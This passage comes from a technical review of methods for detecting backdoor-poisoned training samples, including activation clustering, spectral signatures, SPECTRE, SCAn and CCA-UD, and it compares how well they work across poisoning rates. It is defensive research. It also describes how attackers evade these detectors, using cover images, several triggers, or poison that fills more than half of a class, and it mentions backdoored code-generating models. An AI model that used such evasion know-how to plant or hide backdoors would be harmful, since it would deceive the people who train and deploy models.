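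|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 15.18 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.47 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 23.74 |
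| Speed limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

With reclassification, every poisoned cluster scored 0.13 or less and every clean cluster scored 3.54 or more, so the default threshold of 1 correctly separated the poisoned classes from the clean ones.

Relative size also sorts all twenty cases correctly, but only with a limit between 29% and 30%. The smaller cluster held 29% of the class for the poisoned warning signs and 30% for both the clean 4s and the clean merged digits. A defender who expected less poison could set a lower limit, further from the clean classes, but would then miss the poisoned warning signs.

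The silhouette score is the least reliable. At a threshold of 0.15 it misses three poisoned classes, and at 0.10 it flags three clean ones. A threshold of 0.12 raises no false alarms but still misses the digit 2 and the warning signs. Chen and colleagues write that a poisoned class always scored higher than the same class without poison, but the warning signs scored 0.09 with and without it. K-means had separated the poisoned signs correctly, since the smaller cluster held 29% of the class, close to the 30% that was poisoned, and the new network assigned 99% of that cluster to the source classes. The class contains many kinds of sign, and its poison came from two sources, so samples were probably far from others in their own cluster as well as from samples in the other cluster. The silhouette score doesn't distinguish such a split from an arbitrary one.

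Chen and colleagues concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best automatic rule. They also tried the gap statistic, another measure of whether two clusters fit better than one, with little success. They chose their silhouette threshold by looking at these same ten classes, so it deserves some caution.

Reclassification has weaknesses that these experiments couldn't reveal, because the clusters were almost perfectly pure. If k-means leaves enough poison in the other cluster, the new network can learn the backdoor again and assign the removed samples to the target class, so they would pass as clean. A small remainder may be enough, as the Blended attack in BackdoorBench reached 56% success with only 50 poisoned images. The method can also fail if the defender removes the wrong cluster. Without the clean zeros, the only images labelled 0 would be triggered 9s, so the new network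 would probably misclassify the zeros and the rule would mark them as poisoned. Clean-label poison is also a problem, because a network that classifies the images correctly will give them the labels they already have.

### Looking inside a cluster

Before discarding any data, a person can check what a suspicious cluster contains. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest viewing a mosaic of thumbnails and an average of all the images in the cluster. The mosaic for the smaller cluster of images labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs with Post-it notes. For images labelled 0, the average images were enough to show that one cluster held zeros and the other held 9s.

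For text, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They first reduced words to their stems and filtered out common ones, including the main topics of the whole dataset, so that the differences between the clusters would stand out. Among reviews labelled negative, typical words were "bad" and "dull" in the larger cluster, and "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature in the smaller one. One review in the smaller cluster began "Best indie of the year, so far".

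Inspection is useful even when the trigger is invisible, as long as the poisoned samples are mislabelled. It can also settle cases where the automatic rules disagree, such as the warning signs, and takes a few minutes per class.

### Repairing the network

One way to remove the backdoor is to delete the poisoned samples and train a new network from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster method: relabel the poisoned samples with their source class and continue training the existing network on them. Training on an image of a 4 that contains the trigger but is labelled 4 teaches the network to ignore the trigger.

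In a test on the digit classifier with 33% poison, the repair removed the backdoor in 14 passes through the relabelled samples, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. If the relabelled samples made up a third of the data, the repair needed about a seventeenth as much computation.

Relabelling saves less training than it appears to if the defender used exclusionary reclassification to find the poison. That method already requires training a new network without the suspicious cluster, and if the cluster held all the poison, the new network has no backdoor and needs no repair. Relabelling saves the most when the defender identifies the cluster by its size and determines the source class by inspecting its samples.

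Clustering errors also do more harm with relabelling than with deletion. A clean sample in the wrong cluster is lost if the cluster is deleted, but gets a false label if the cluster is relabelled. Poison from several classes needs several new labels, so a single source class for the whole cluster would be wrong for the warning signs. Even when there is only one source class, the new network may not identify it clearly. When Chen and colleagues removed the poisoned "speed limit" signs, the new network classified only 45% of them as stop signs, although all of them were.

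### Activation clustering today

IBM added activation clustering to its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced the release with sample code for image classification. The library has since moved to the Linux Foundation's AI group, LF AI & Data, whose *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home* lists it as a graduated project.

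Current implementations keep the same procedure but change the details. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* can reduce the activations with PCA, FastICA or t-SNE, but clusters them only with k-means. It can treat the smaller cluster as poison or judge by the distance between clusters. Relying on size alone is risky because every class has a smaller cluster. In the ten clean classes above, this rule would discard between 30% and 47% of the data. The toolbox can then recheck suspicious clusters by exclusionary reclassification and relabel those that still look like poison. Its repair function lets the user set a tolerable success rate for the backdoor, 1% by default, and trains for at most 50 passes. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade the method, but the toolbox's documentation now refers users to later research on its limitations.

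TrojanVision, another library of backdoor attacks and defences, combines two of the original rules in its *training_filtering*. By default, it checks cluster sizes only if the silhouette score passes a threshold of 0.1, then flags clusters that hold less than 35% of the class. On the published figures, this combination would miss the poisoned warning signs, and the digit 2 would be borderline. It would also wrongly flag one clean class, the merged digits. The 35% limit alone would catch all ten poisoned classes but wrongly flag two clean ones.

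Researchers now use activation clustering mainly as a baseline for comparison with newer defences. The documentation for *defense.ac*, in the benchmark BackdoorBench, describes a version that reduces the activations by PCA, filters the data and retrains the network on what is left. Another version, *detection_pretrain.ac*, stops after detection and reports the true and false positive rates. Two papers that report results for "activation clustering" may therefore have tested different decision rules.

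Activation clustering can also form part of a larger defence. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant uses activation clustering and a spectral test to pick out suspicious samples, then trains a small generative model to imitate them. A central server combines these models and uses their output to remove the backdoor from the finished classifier. The defence cut the attack success rate to as little as 3.88% with accuracy above 91%, but this result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the clustering contributed.

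Tamang recently tested the clustering by itself, using PCA and a 35% size limit, with five training runs at each poisoning rate. On the chest X-rays, the clustering flagged an average of at least 99.5% of the poisoned samples at every rate. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 91.6% of them at a poisoning rate of 1% and 96.0% at 5%, but nothing at 10%, where half of the target class was poisoned.

The size limit didn't always prevent false alarms on clean data either. Tamang's detector raised none on clean X-rays, but in two of the five runs on clean CIFAR-10 it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. Tamang reports these as about 3% of the dataset and does not identify the cause. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so each figure could also be the smaller cluster of a single class, with 34.6% or 30.0% of its images, just under the limit. Chen and colleagues' clean 4s, which split 30% to 70%, would have set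 off the same false alarm.

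## Spectral, statistical and density-based tests for a hidden group

Activation clustering fails when k-means splits a class along a natural difference instead of isolating the poison, or when the poison isn't the smaller of the two clusters. Other detectors avoid one or both problems, usually by using extra information from the defender, such as an estimate of the amount of poison or a few samples known to be clean.

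### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues, which dates from the same year as activation clustering, doesn't split a class at all. It gives each sample a score and removes those with the highest:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Take the representations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of all samples with one label and subtract their mean $\bar r$ from each.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$, the unit vector along which the class varies most.
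4. Score each sample by its squared projection on that direction, $\tau_i = \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the $1.5m$ samples with the highest scores, where $m$ is the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The factor of 1.5 allows for clean samples that score higher than some poisoned samples. If the attacker added more than $1.5m$ poisoned samples, some will remain even if the ranking is perfect.

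The method removes samples from every class because it does not determine which classes are poisoned. With $m = 500$ on CIFAR-10, it discards 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. In the experiments, the retrained networks were still about as accurate on ordinary images as a network trained on clean data. Losing 14% of the clean samples might do more harm with a smaller dataset.

The evidence that poison affects the direction of greatest variance comes from two experiments, in which poisoned images of planes were labelled as birds and poisoned images of cars as cats. The table gives the three largest singular values of each class. The square of a singular value is the variance in that direction multiplied by the number of samples.

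| Samples with the label | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

Singular values grow with the number of samples, even if the variance is unchanged. Adding 500 images would by itself have raised the largest value from 1,194 to about 1,252 for birds and from 1,017 to about 1,067 for cats. The measured increases were far larger and mostly confined to one direction. The cats therefore show the same pattern as the birds, with a new widest direction and the old ones almost unchanged.

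The planes moved the mean representation of the bird class but only increased its length from 78.75 to 78.86, so a cruder test that compared lengths would not have detected the change.

Large variation within a class could mask the direction that separates poisoned samples from clean ones. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned car in all eight runs, despite the difference between cats and dogs.

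The earlier separability lemma requires the poison to be a minority of its class, and the score becomes unreliable as the poison approaches half of the class. Tamang measured an AUROC of 0.545, little better than guessing, when half of the target class in CIFAR-10 was poisoned. The method also depends on a trigger that the network represents strongly. For code-generating models poisoned without an explicit trigger, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports an F1 score of at most 0.34, even with 20% poison.

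### SPECTRE and the problem of rescaling

Spectral signatures fail when the clean samples vary more in some other direction than the class does in the direction that separates poisoned from clean samples. SPECTRE, a method by Hayase and colleagues, does not require the poison's direction to have the most variance. It first rescales the data so that the clean samples vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. Any direction that still has extra variance is suspicious.

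The difficulty is that the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. Suppose 125 poisoned images join 5,000 clean ones, and their mean lies $\delta = 4\sigma$ from the clean mean. In the mixture model, the variance along the line between the means is

$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2 = 1.38\sigma^2.$$

If the clean images have a variance of $4\sigma^2$ in some unrelated direction, the spectral score uses that direction and misses the poison. Dividing the variance in each direction by the clean variance there gives 1.38 along the poison's direction and 1 along the unrelated one, so the poison stands out.

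Ordinary rescaling uses the variance of the whole class, including the poisoned samples. It divides 1.38 by 1.38 and 4 by 4, so every direction ends up with a variance of exactly 1. Wang, Hayase and colleagues give this as the reason a robust estimate is necessary.

SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with an algorithm that tolerates some poison. The algorithm repeatedly looks for samples that lie further out than a normal distribution would allow, discards them and recalculates. Each representation $h$ then becomes

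$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu).$$

The guarantee for this estimate requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, far more than the 5,000 available for representations of 4,096 numbers. Hayase and colleagues therefore first project the representations onto the $k$ directions in which they vary most. This also lowers the threshold for chance variation given earlier. In the example, the poison adds 0.38 to the variance, which exceeds the threshold of $\sqrt{k/n} = 0.14$ for 100 dimensions but not the 0.89 for all 4,096.

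No single number of dimensions $k$ suited every attack. In one experiment with 500 clean-label samples, SPECTRE worked best with at most 55 dimensions, because the clean data was too irregular in the narrower directions. In another with only 31 poisoned images, it needed at least 85, because the poison's direction wasn't among the first ones. Hayase and colleagues run the filter for many values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest average outlier score. Across their attacks, this removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. With $k$ fixed at 100, the figures were 86.8% and 4%.

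### Scoring more than one direction

Even after rescaling, a single direction may not capture all the poison. An attacker can divide the poisoned images into two or three groups, each with a different pixel as its trigger, and show all the pixels together at test time. The poison then spreads over several directions. Dong, Hopkins and Li's *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) starts from the observation that any direction with a variance far above 1 must be due to outliers, not just the widest one. SPECTRE uses a version of the score proposed there:

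$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the rescaled data, and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2$ is the data's largest variance in any direction. The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions with more variance, and $\alpha$ controls how much more. At $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally and the score is proportional to the sample's squared length. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the direction with the most variance counts, as in spectral signatures.

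Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$ throughout. When 500 images carried a single-pixel trigger, this setting left no poisoned images in the data, while using only the widest direction left 118. When 62 images were divided among three triggers, both methods left five poisoned images, and counting all directions equally left 22.

### SPECTRE with little poison

SPECTRE's advantage is greatest when there are few poisoned samples. The table shows results for poisoned truck images labelled as deer in CIFAR-10, with a single pixel as the trigger and 5,000 clean images of deer. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker added.

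| Poisoned images | Attack success without a defence | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Poison removed by clustering | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 2 | 59 |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Filtering with SPECTRE and retraining left attack success at 0.1% or less in every row. SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images when there were only 15, but that was too few to install the backdoor. For this attack, no amount of poison tested both worked and escaped detection.

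A separate comparison isolates the effect of robust rescaling. Of 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 124 with robust rescaling, 51 with ordinary rescaling and none without rescaling. With ordinary rescaling, it probably caught some because they still lay unusually far from the class mean, even though their direction no longer stood out.

Clustering did better than the table suggests. Hayase and colleagues identified for the method which cluster had the larger share of poison, but then removed a random selection of that cluster's images instead of all of them. With 500 poisoned images, half of the 750 removed images were poisoned, so discarding the entire cluster might have caught far more, though it would also have removed more clean images. With 125 poisoned images, only about 6% of the removed images were poisoned, compared with 2.4% of the whole class. Clustering would give about that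 figure if it split the class roughly in half with most of the poison on one side, and a rule based on cluster size would not have flagged such a split.

The paper also claims that spectral signatures can strengthen an attack by removing clean images. With 125 poisoned images, the filter removed none of them and attack success rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after retraining. But in the same experiment with three triggers, the filter again removed no poison and attack success fell from 61.6% to 34.8%. Much of the change may be variation between training runs.

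SPECTRE can also fail when an attack uses several triggers. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes. With a single trigger, SPECTRE removed at least 118 of 125 poisoned images for every pair. With three triggers, it removed at most one of the 125 in three of the nine pairs, and attack success after retraining was between 21% and 67%. The researchers suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations at an earlier layer than the one they examined. If so, rescaling the representations at the examined layer could not separate them.

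The method needs no clean data, but it needs to know the amount of poison, which determines both the robust estimate and the number of images to remove. It identifies the target class as the one with the highest average outlier score. This was correct in every attack with a success rate above 33%, and it means the other nine classes lose no clean images. However, the method always selects a class, so on an unpoisoned dataset it would remove clean images from whichever class scored highest.

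### SCAn: one group or two?

SPECTRE has to infer how clean samples vary from a class that may be poisoned. The Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn) of Tang and colleagues learns this from other data instead. It describes each representation as the sum of an identity, shared by the whole class, and a variation:

$$r = \mu_t + e.$$

In a photograph of a face, the identity would cover the features that belong to one person, and the variation pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class, so a defender can estimate its covariance $S$ from a small clean set and apply it to a class that might be poisoned.

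SCAn next divides each class into two groups. It starts from a random division, then repeatedly estimates the two means and assigns each sample to the mean that fits it better, until the assignments stop changing. This is close to k-means with two clusters, except that $S$ determines the distances. Differences along directions in which clean samples vary a lot therefore add little to the distance.

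The test statistic measures how much better two groups fit than one. If $\mu_{j(r)}$ is the mean of the group to which SCAn assigned $r$, then

$$J_t = \sum_r \Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j(r)})^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_{j(r)})\Big].$$

Two groups fit any class better than one, even a clean class, so $J_t$ is always positive in practice. What matters is how it compares with the other classes. The published formula simplifies to

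$$J_t^* = \frac{\lvert J_t - \operatorname{median}(J)\rvert}{1.4826\,\operatorname{MAD}(J)},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the classes' values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes this comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. SCAn flags a class if $J_t^*$ exceeds $e^2$, about 7.4. The comparison breaks down if the attacker poisons more than half of the classes. It could also produce false alarms when classes differ greatly in size, because $J_t$ is a sum over samples and tends to be larger for large classes.

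Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to counter an attack that makes poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. Besides the poisoned images, the attacker adds "cover" images, which carry the trigger but come from other classes and are correctly labelled. The network then has to learn that the trigger changes the label only for images from the source class, so the trigger no longer dominates the representation. On traffic signs, with 2% poisoned images and 0.1% cover images, the attack success rate was 97.0% for the source class and 12.1% for the others.

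The comparison of SCAn with activation clustering used 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign networks and 320 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each kind of attack. The rates below are for whole classes, so a false positive is a clean class that the detector flagged. The cut-offs were set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes.

| Attack | Data | False positives, activation clustering | False positives, SCAn |
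|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Traffic signs | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| With cover images | Traffic signs | 77.5% | 0.15% |
| With cover images | CIFAR-10 | 21.1% | 0% |

In these tests, SCAn did no better than activation clustering against ordinary attacks but far better against attacks with cover images. The decision rule may explain part of that difference, because Tang and colleagues judged activation clustering by its silhouette score, the least reliable of the three rules in Chen and colleagues' results. Tang and colleagues also state that spectral signatures fail against attacks with cover images, but they give no figures.

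SCAn needs little clean data. Tang and colleagues began with a clean set 10% the size of the whole dataset, but 0.3% was still enough. SCAn also worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of the clean set were poisoned. With a 1% clean set, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets.

The assumption of shared variation is most plausible for tasks such as recognising faces or traffic signs. It's less obvious that birds and trucks vary in the same way, though SCAn also worked on CIFAR-10.

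### Why poison need not be the minority

The statistic $J_t$ doesn't require the poison to be a minority of its class. Like k-means, SCAn can separate the two groups in a half-poisoned class, but the defender must still decide which one to discard.

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, by Guo, Tondi and Barni, describes CCA-UD, a method that identifies poisoned clusters without counting their samples. Unlike activation clustering, it does not assume that each class contains two clusters or that the smaller one is poisoned.

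For each class, it first reduces each sample's representation to two numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring samples together, and then clusters the results with DBSCAN, which groups samples in dense regions. A sample is a core point if at least 20 samples, including itself, lie within a distance of 0.8. Core points within that distance of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other samples within that distance of them. The data determine the number of clusters, so a varied class can form several, and a small dense group can form its own cluster next to a large one.

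Samples that belong to no cluster count as poison. A very small attack with fewer than 20 isolated samples can't form a cluster under these settings, but this rule would still flag those samples as outliers.

The second stage tests whether a cluster behaves like a trigger. Let $\bar r_k$ be the mean representation of cluster $k$ in class $t$, and $\bar r_{\text{clean}}$ the mean of a few samples of that class known to be clean. The difference is

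$$\beta_k = \bar r_k - \bar r_{\text{clean}}.$$

CCA-UD adds $\beta_k$ to the representations of clean samples from all the other classes, replaces any negative numbers with zero, and passes the results through the rest of the network. If the share of these samples that the network now assigns to class $t$ reaches a cut-off, CCA-UD treats the cluster as poison. The defender sets the cut-off using samples known to be clean. It was only 2% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on a set of face photographs.

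For a poisoned cluster, $\beta_k$ is approximately $\Delta$, the difference between the poisoned and clean means, so it includes the shift that the trigger causes. Adding it to a picture's representation should have much the same effect as putting the trigger on the picture. For a clean cluster, $\beta_k$ only reflects ordinary variation within the class, so adding it shouldn't make the model classify a ship as a bird.

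Neither step depends on how many samples the cluster contains. The known clean samples fix the reference point, so it does not move even if most of the class is poisoned. Outlier scores rely instead on the class mean, which poisoned samples shift.

### How CCA-UD performed

Guo and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a 3 × 3-pixel trigger and false labels, varying the poisoned share of the target class from 2.5% to 55%.

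| Poisoned share of the class | AUROC, activation clustering | AUROC, SCAn | AUROC, CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.810 | 0.949 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.001 means that activation clustering and SCAn separated the two groups almost perfectly at 55% but labelled the clean samples as poison. The error came entirely from the rule that the smaller group is poisoned.

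SCAn would probably have picked the right group here under a different rule. Guo and colleagues discarded its smaller group, but Tang and colleagues also describe a version that checks new inputs one at a time and treats the group with fewer known clean samples as the poison. The reversal also didn't always happen. On traffic signs at 55% poison, activation clustering scored 0.869 and SCAn 0.891, against 0.999 for CCA-UD.

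CCA-UD also performed well on other data. Against a clean-label attack on pictures of clothing, its AUROC was at least 0.995 at every poisoning share tested, from 6.9% to 45%. On photographs of faces, where samples of one class vary more, it detected 98.8% of the poison with almost no false positives. On the same photographs, SCAn detected 80.0% and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the clean samples in the poisoned class. Guo and colleagues also found that SCAn performed poorly when the trigger differed from image to image, and that it took more than seven days to process representations of 9,216 numbers.

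These averages only include attacks that succeeded at least 90% of the time, so they don't show how CCA-UD handles weaker backdoors. False alarms were also more common on the digits than on CIFAR-10 and the faces, where the rate for clean classes was 0.3% or less. Guo and colleagues set the cut-off so that CCA-UD would flag about 5% of known clean samples, and on an unpoisoned training set of 60,000 digits it wrongly flagged 5.1%, or about 3,000 images.

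Cluster Impurity, a 2019 method, also avoids the minority assumption. It fits several Gaussian clusters to each class, blurs the images in each cluster and checks whether the network's predictions change. It needs no clean data, and when Guo and colleagues compared it with CCA-UD, its AUROC on the digits was still 0.953 at 55% poison. The method works only if blurring destroys the trigger, and its average AUROC was only 0.178 against a smooth gradient laid over the whole image. It also fails against clean-label poison, because the network gives those images the same label with or without the trigger.

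### What each method requires

The table compares the conditions under which each method can be expected to work.

| Method | Size of the poisoned group | Clean data | Amount of poison | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering with the size rule | Smaller than the clean group | None | Upper limit on the poisoned share | The poison is the most prominent division in the class |
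| Spectral signatures | Well below half of the class | None | Upper limit on the number of poisoned samples | The poison creates the widest direction |
| SPECTRE | A minority of the class | None | Estimate needed | Clean samples are roughly normally distributed |
| SCAn | Any size for flagging a class; smaller than the clean group if size decides which samples to discard | Small set, 0.3% to 10% of the data in tests | Not needed | All classes vary in the same way, and most classes are clean |
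| Cluster Impurity | Any size | None | Not needed | The labels are false and blurring destroys the trigger |
| CCA-UD | Any size | A few samples of every class | Not needed | The poison's shift also works on samples from other classes |

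## How detection changes as the poisoning rate rises

Adding poison helps a defender by making the network respond more reliably to the trigger and by adding variance to the target class. It also raises ε, the poisoned share of the target class, and many detectors work only while the poison is a clear minority. Detection therefore tends to improve as ε rises from a few per cent, but several methods fail once ε reaches somewhere between a third and a half. Studies seem to disagree partly because they report the overall poisoning rate p instead of ε.

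### From 250 to 500 poisoned images

Tran and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 support the view that poisoned images are easier to detect when there are more of them. In one attack, their spectral filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images (ε = 4.8%) but only 7 of 500 (ε = 9.1%). In another, the number missed fell from 24 to 0. Attack success before filtering rose from 74% to 90% for the first attack and from 83% to 92% for the second, while clean accuracy stayed near 92%.

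Across all 18 attacks, the filter missed 116 of 4,500 poisoned images (2.6%) at the lower poisoning rate and 19 of 9,000 (0.2%) at the higher rate. For one attack, the number of missed images rose from 1 to 4, but these counts are too small to mean much.

Nearly all of the improvement came from attacks that the network had learned poorly. With 250 images, six of the 18 attacks had a success rate below 90%, and these six accounted for 113 of the 116 missed images. Extra poisoned images may therefore help detection mainly by strengthening the network's response to the trigger, which moves the poisoned group further from the clean one. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of having a larger poisoned group.

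*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) reports the same pattern more widely. Detectors found more of the poison when the backdoor worked better, and their results were unstable when the attacker used little poison or a faint trigger. The paper strengthens the backdoor by changing the training algorithm, since a defender can't do so by adding poison. With this change, detectors caught 34 percentage points more of the poison on average.

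The results of Tran and colleagues provide less evidence about the trade-off than they seem to, because the researchers set the filter using the true amount of poison and the poisoned images it missed did little harm. With 57 of them still in the data, the attack success rate after retraining was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

### BackdoorBench and the fully poisoned class

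Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They conclude that a higher rate doesn't always help the attacker and can make the attack easier to defend against, because more poison amplifies the difference between poisoned and clean samples.

One defence isolates the samples whose loss falls fastest early in training. In a test on CIFAR-10 against LC, a clean-label attack, none of the 500 isolated samples were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were poisoned when it was 10%.

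Raising the poisoning rate of a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 10% raises ε, the poisoned fraction of the target class, from 50% to 100%. The class then has no clean samples for a detector to separate from the poison, but the drop in clean accuracy would reveal the attack anyway.

At a 5% poisoning rate, none of the 500 chosen images were poisoned, although a random choice would have included about 25 poisoned ones. This suggests that the network learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones, probably because LC distorts its images to make their real content harder to recognise.

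The other two examples that Wu and colleagues examine in detail have the same problem. In one, fine-tuning on clean images weakened the LC backdoor much more at a 10% poisoning rate than at 5%. They attribute this to a poorer fit to clean data, since the backdoored network classified 92% of the fine-tuning images correctly at 10% and 99% at 5%. A network that failed on the entire target class and got everything else right would score 90%. In the other example, a pruning defence removed 466 neurons at 10% and 328 at 5%, but the attack was also clean-label. All three examples therefore compare a half-poisoned class with a fully poisoned one, and don't show what happens when a smaller share of the class is poisoned.

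Better evidence comes from detectors that examine the finished model instead of individual training samples. These detectors don't compare samples within a class, so they don't need most of the class to be clean. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) raised the poisoning rate to 10% for four attacks on CIFAR-10, and detection improved substantially. At that rate, one existing detector, MMBD, scored between 66% and 98%, depending on the attack.

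### Attack success after filtering

The same benchmark also contains evidence against the trade-off. After activation clustering or spectral filtering, attack success mostly rose with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the filters miss more poisoned samples when the training set contains more of them.

Attack success after filtering can rise with the poisoning rate even if the filter catches the same fraction of poisoned images every time, because it depends on how many remain. In BackdoorBench, 250 BadNets images gave an attack success rate of about 50% without a defence. To leave only 250, a filter has to catch half of 500 poisoned images but 95% of 5,000. Attack success can therefore rise even when the filter catches a larger fraction.

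*ASSET* (2023) tested detection methods against the BadNets and Blended attacks and found that most existing ones worked better at low poisoning rates and failed as the rate increased. Its own method worked when anywhere from 25 images to half the training set was poisoned.

### Tamang's forty runs

Tamang's September 2026 study shows where two standard detectors stop working. It used CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. The trigger was a 3 × 3 square in the corner, and the classifier was a small residual network trained for ten passes through the data. Tamang ran each dataset five times at poisoning rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%.

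The backdoor worked at every rate above zero. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 91.7%, 96.5% and 97.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.9% without poison to 76.2% at the highest rate. On the X-rays, attack success was at least 98.9%. One X-ray run at 10% had a clean accuracy of only 46.8%, lower than always answering "pneumonia" would give, and Tamang doesn't know why. The other four runs averaged 82.8%, compared with 86.6% without poison.

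The first four columns of the table describe the runs and give Tamang's results. The last two columns are calculations explained below.

| Data and poisoning rate | Within-class share (ε) | Poison caught by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible AUROC | Estimated AUROC within the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.94 |
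| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.58 |
| X-rays, 1% | 3.7% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16.2% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 1.00 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28.0% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.99 |

As the poisoning rate rose on CIFAR-10, clustering improved slightly and then failed. At a rate of 10%, the detector flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. The likely cause is the 35% limit on cluster size. If the clusters separate poisoned images from clean ones exactly, the poisoned cluster exceeds this limit at a poisoning rate of about 5.4% with ten balanced classes, and about 0.54% with a hundred.

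Tamang didn't check whether k-means had separated the two groups before the limit suppressed the flags. It may well have separated them, as it did on Guo and colleagues' handwritten digits at a 55% poisoning rate.

Raising the limit would cause more false alarms, because the detector would flag more clean classes that split unevenly. It already raised false alarms in two of the five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data.

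### Why the spectral scores fell

The spectral AUROC fell steadily on both datasets, but on the X-rays the decline comes almost entirely from how Tamang scored the images. Tamang replaced each image's spectral score with its percentile rank within its class, then apparently computed the AUROC from these ranks across all classes. Even a clean class has a top tenth, so some clean images from other classes outrank the poisoned ones however well the detector works.

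If the poison fills the top of the target class, its average rank is $1-\varepsilon/2$. Let $w$ be the share of all clean images that carry the target label. The highest possible AUROC is then

$$1-(1-w)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The X-ray results match this ceiling almost exactly, so the ranking within the target class was nearly perfect at all three rates. The ceiling also explains why, in the run described earlier, the 235 most suspicious X-rays included only 31.1% of the poisoned images. Those 235 were the top 5% of each class, so only about 72 of them came from the target class.

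The AUROC within the target class, $A$, can be estimated by solving

$$\text{reported AUROC} = wA+(1-w)\left[(1-\varepsilon)A+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right].$$

On CIFAR-10, the ranking was still good when a third of the class was poisoned, but it was poor when half was.

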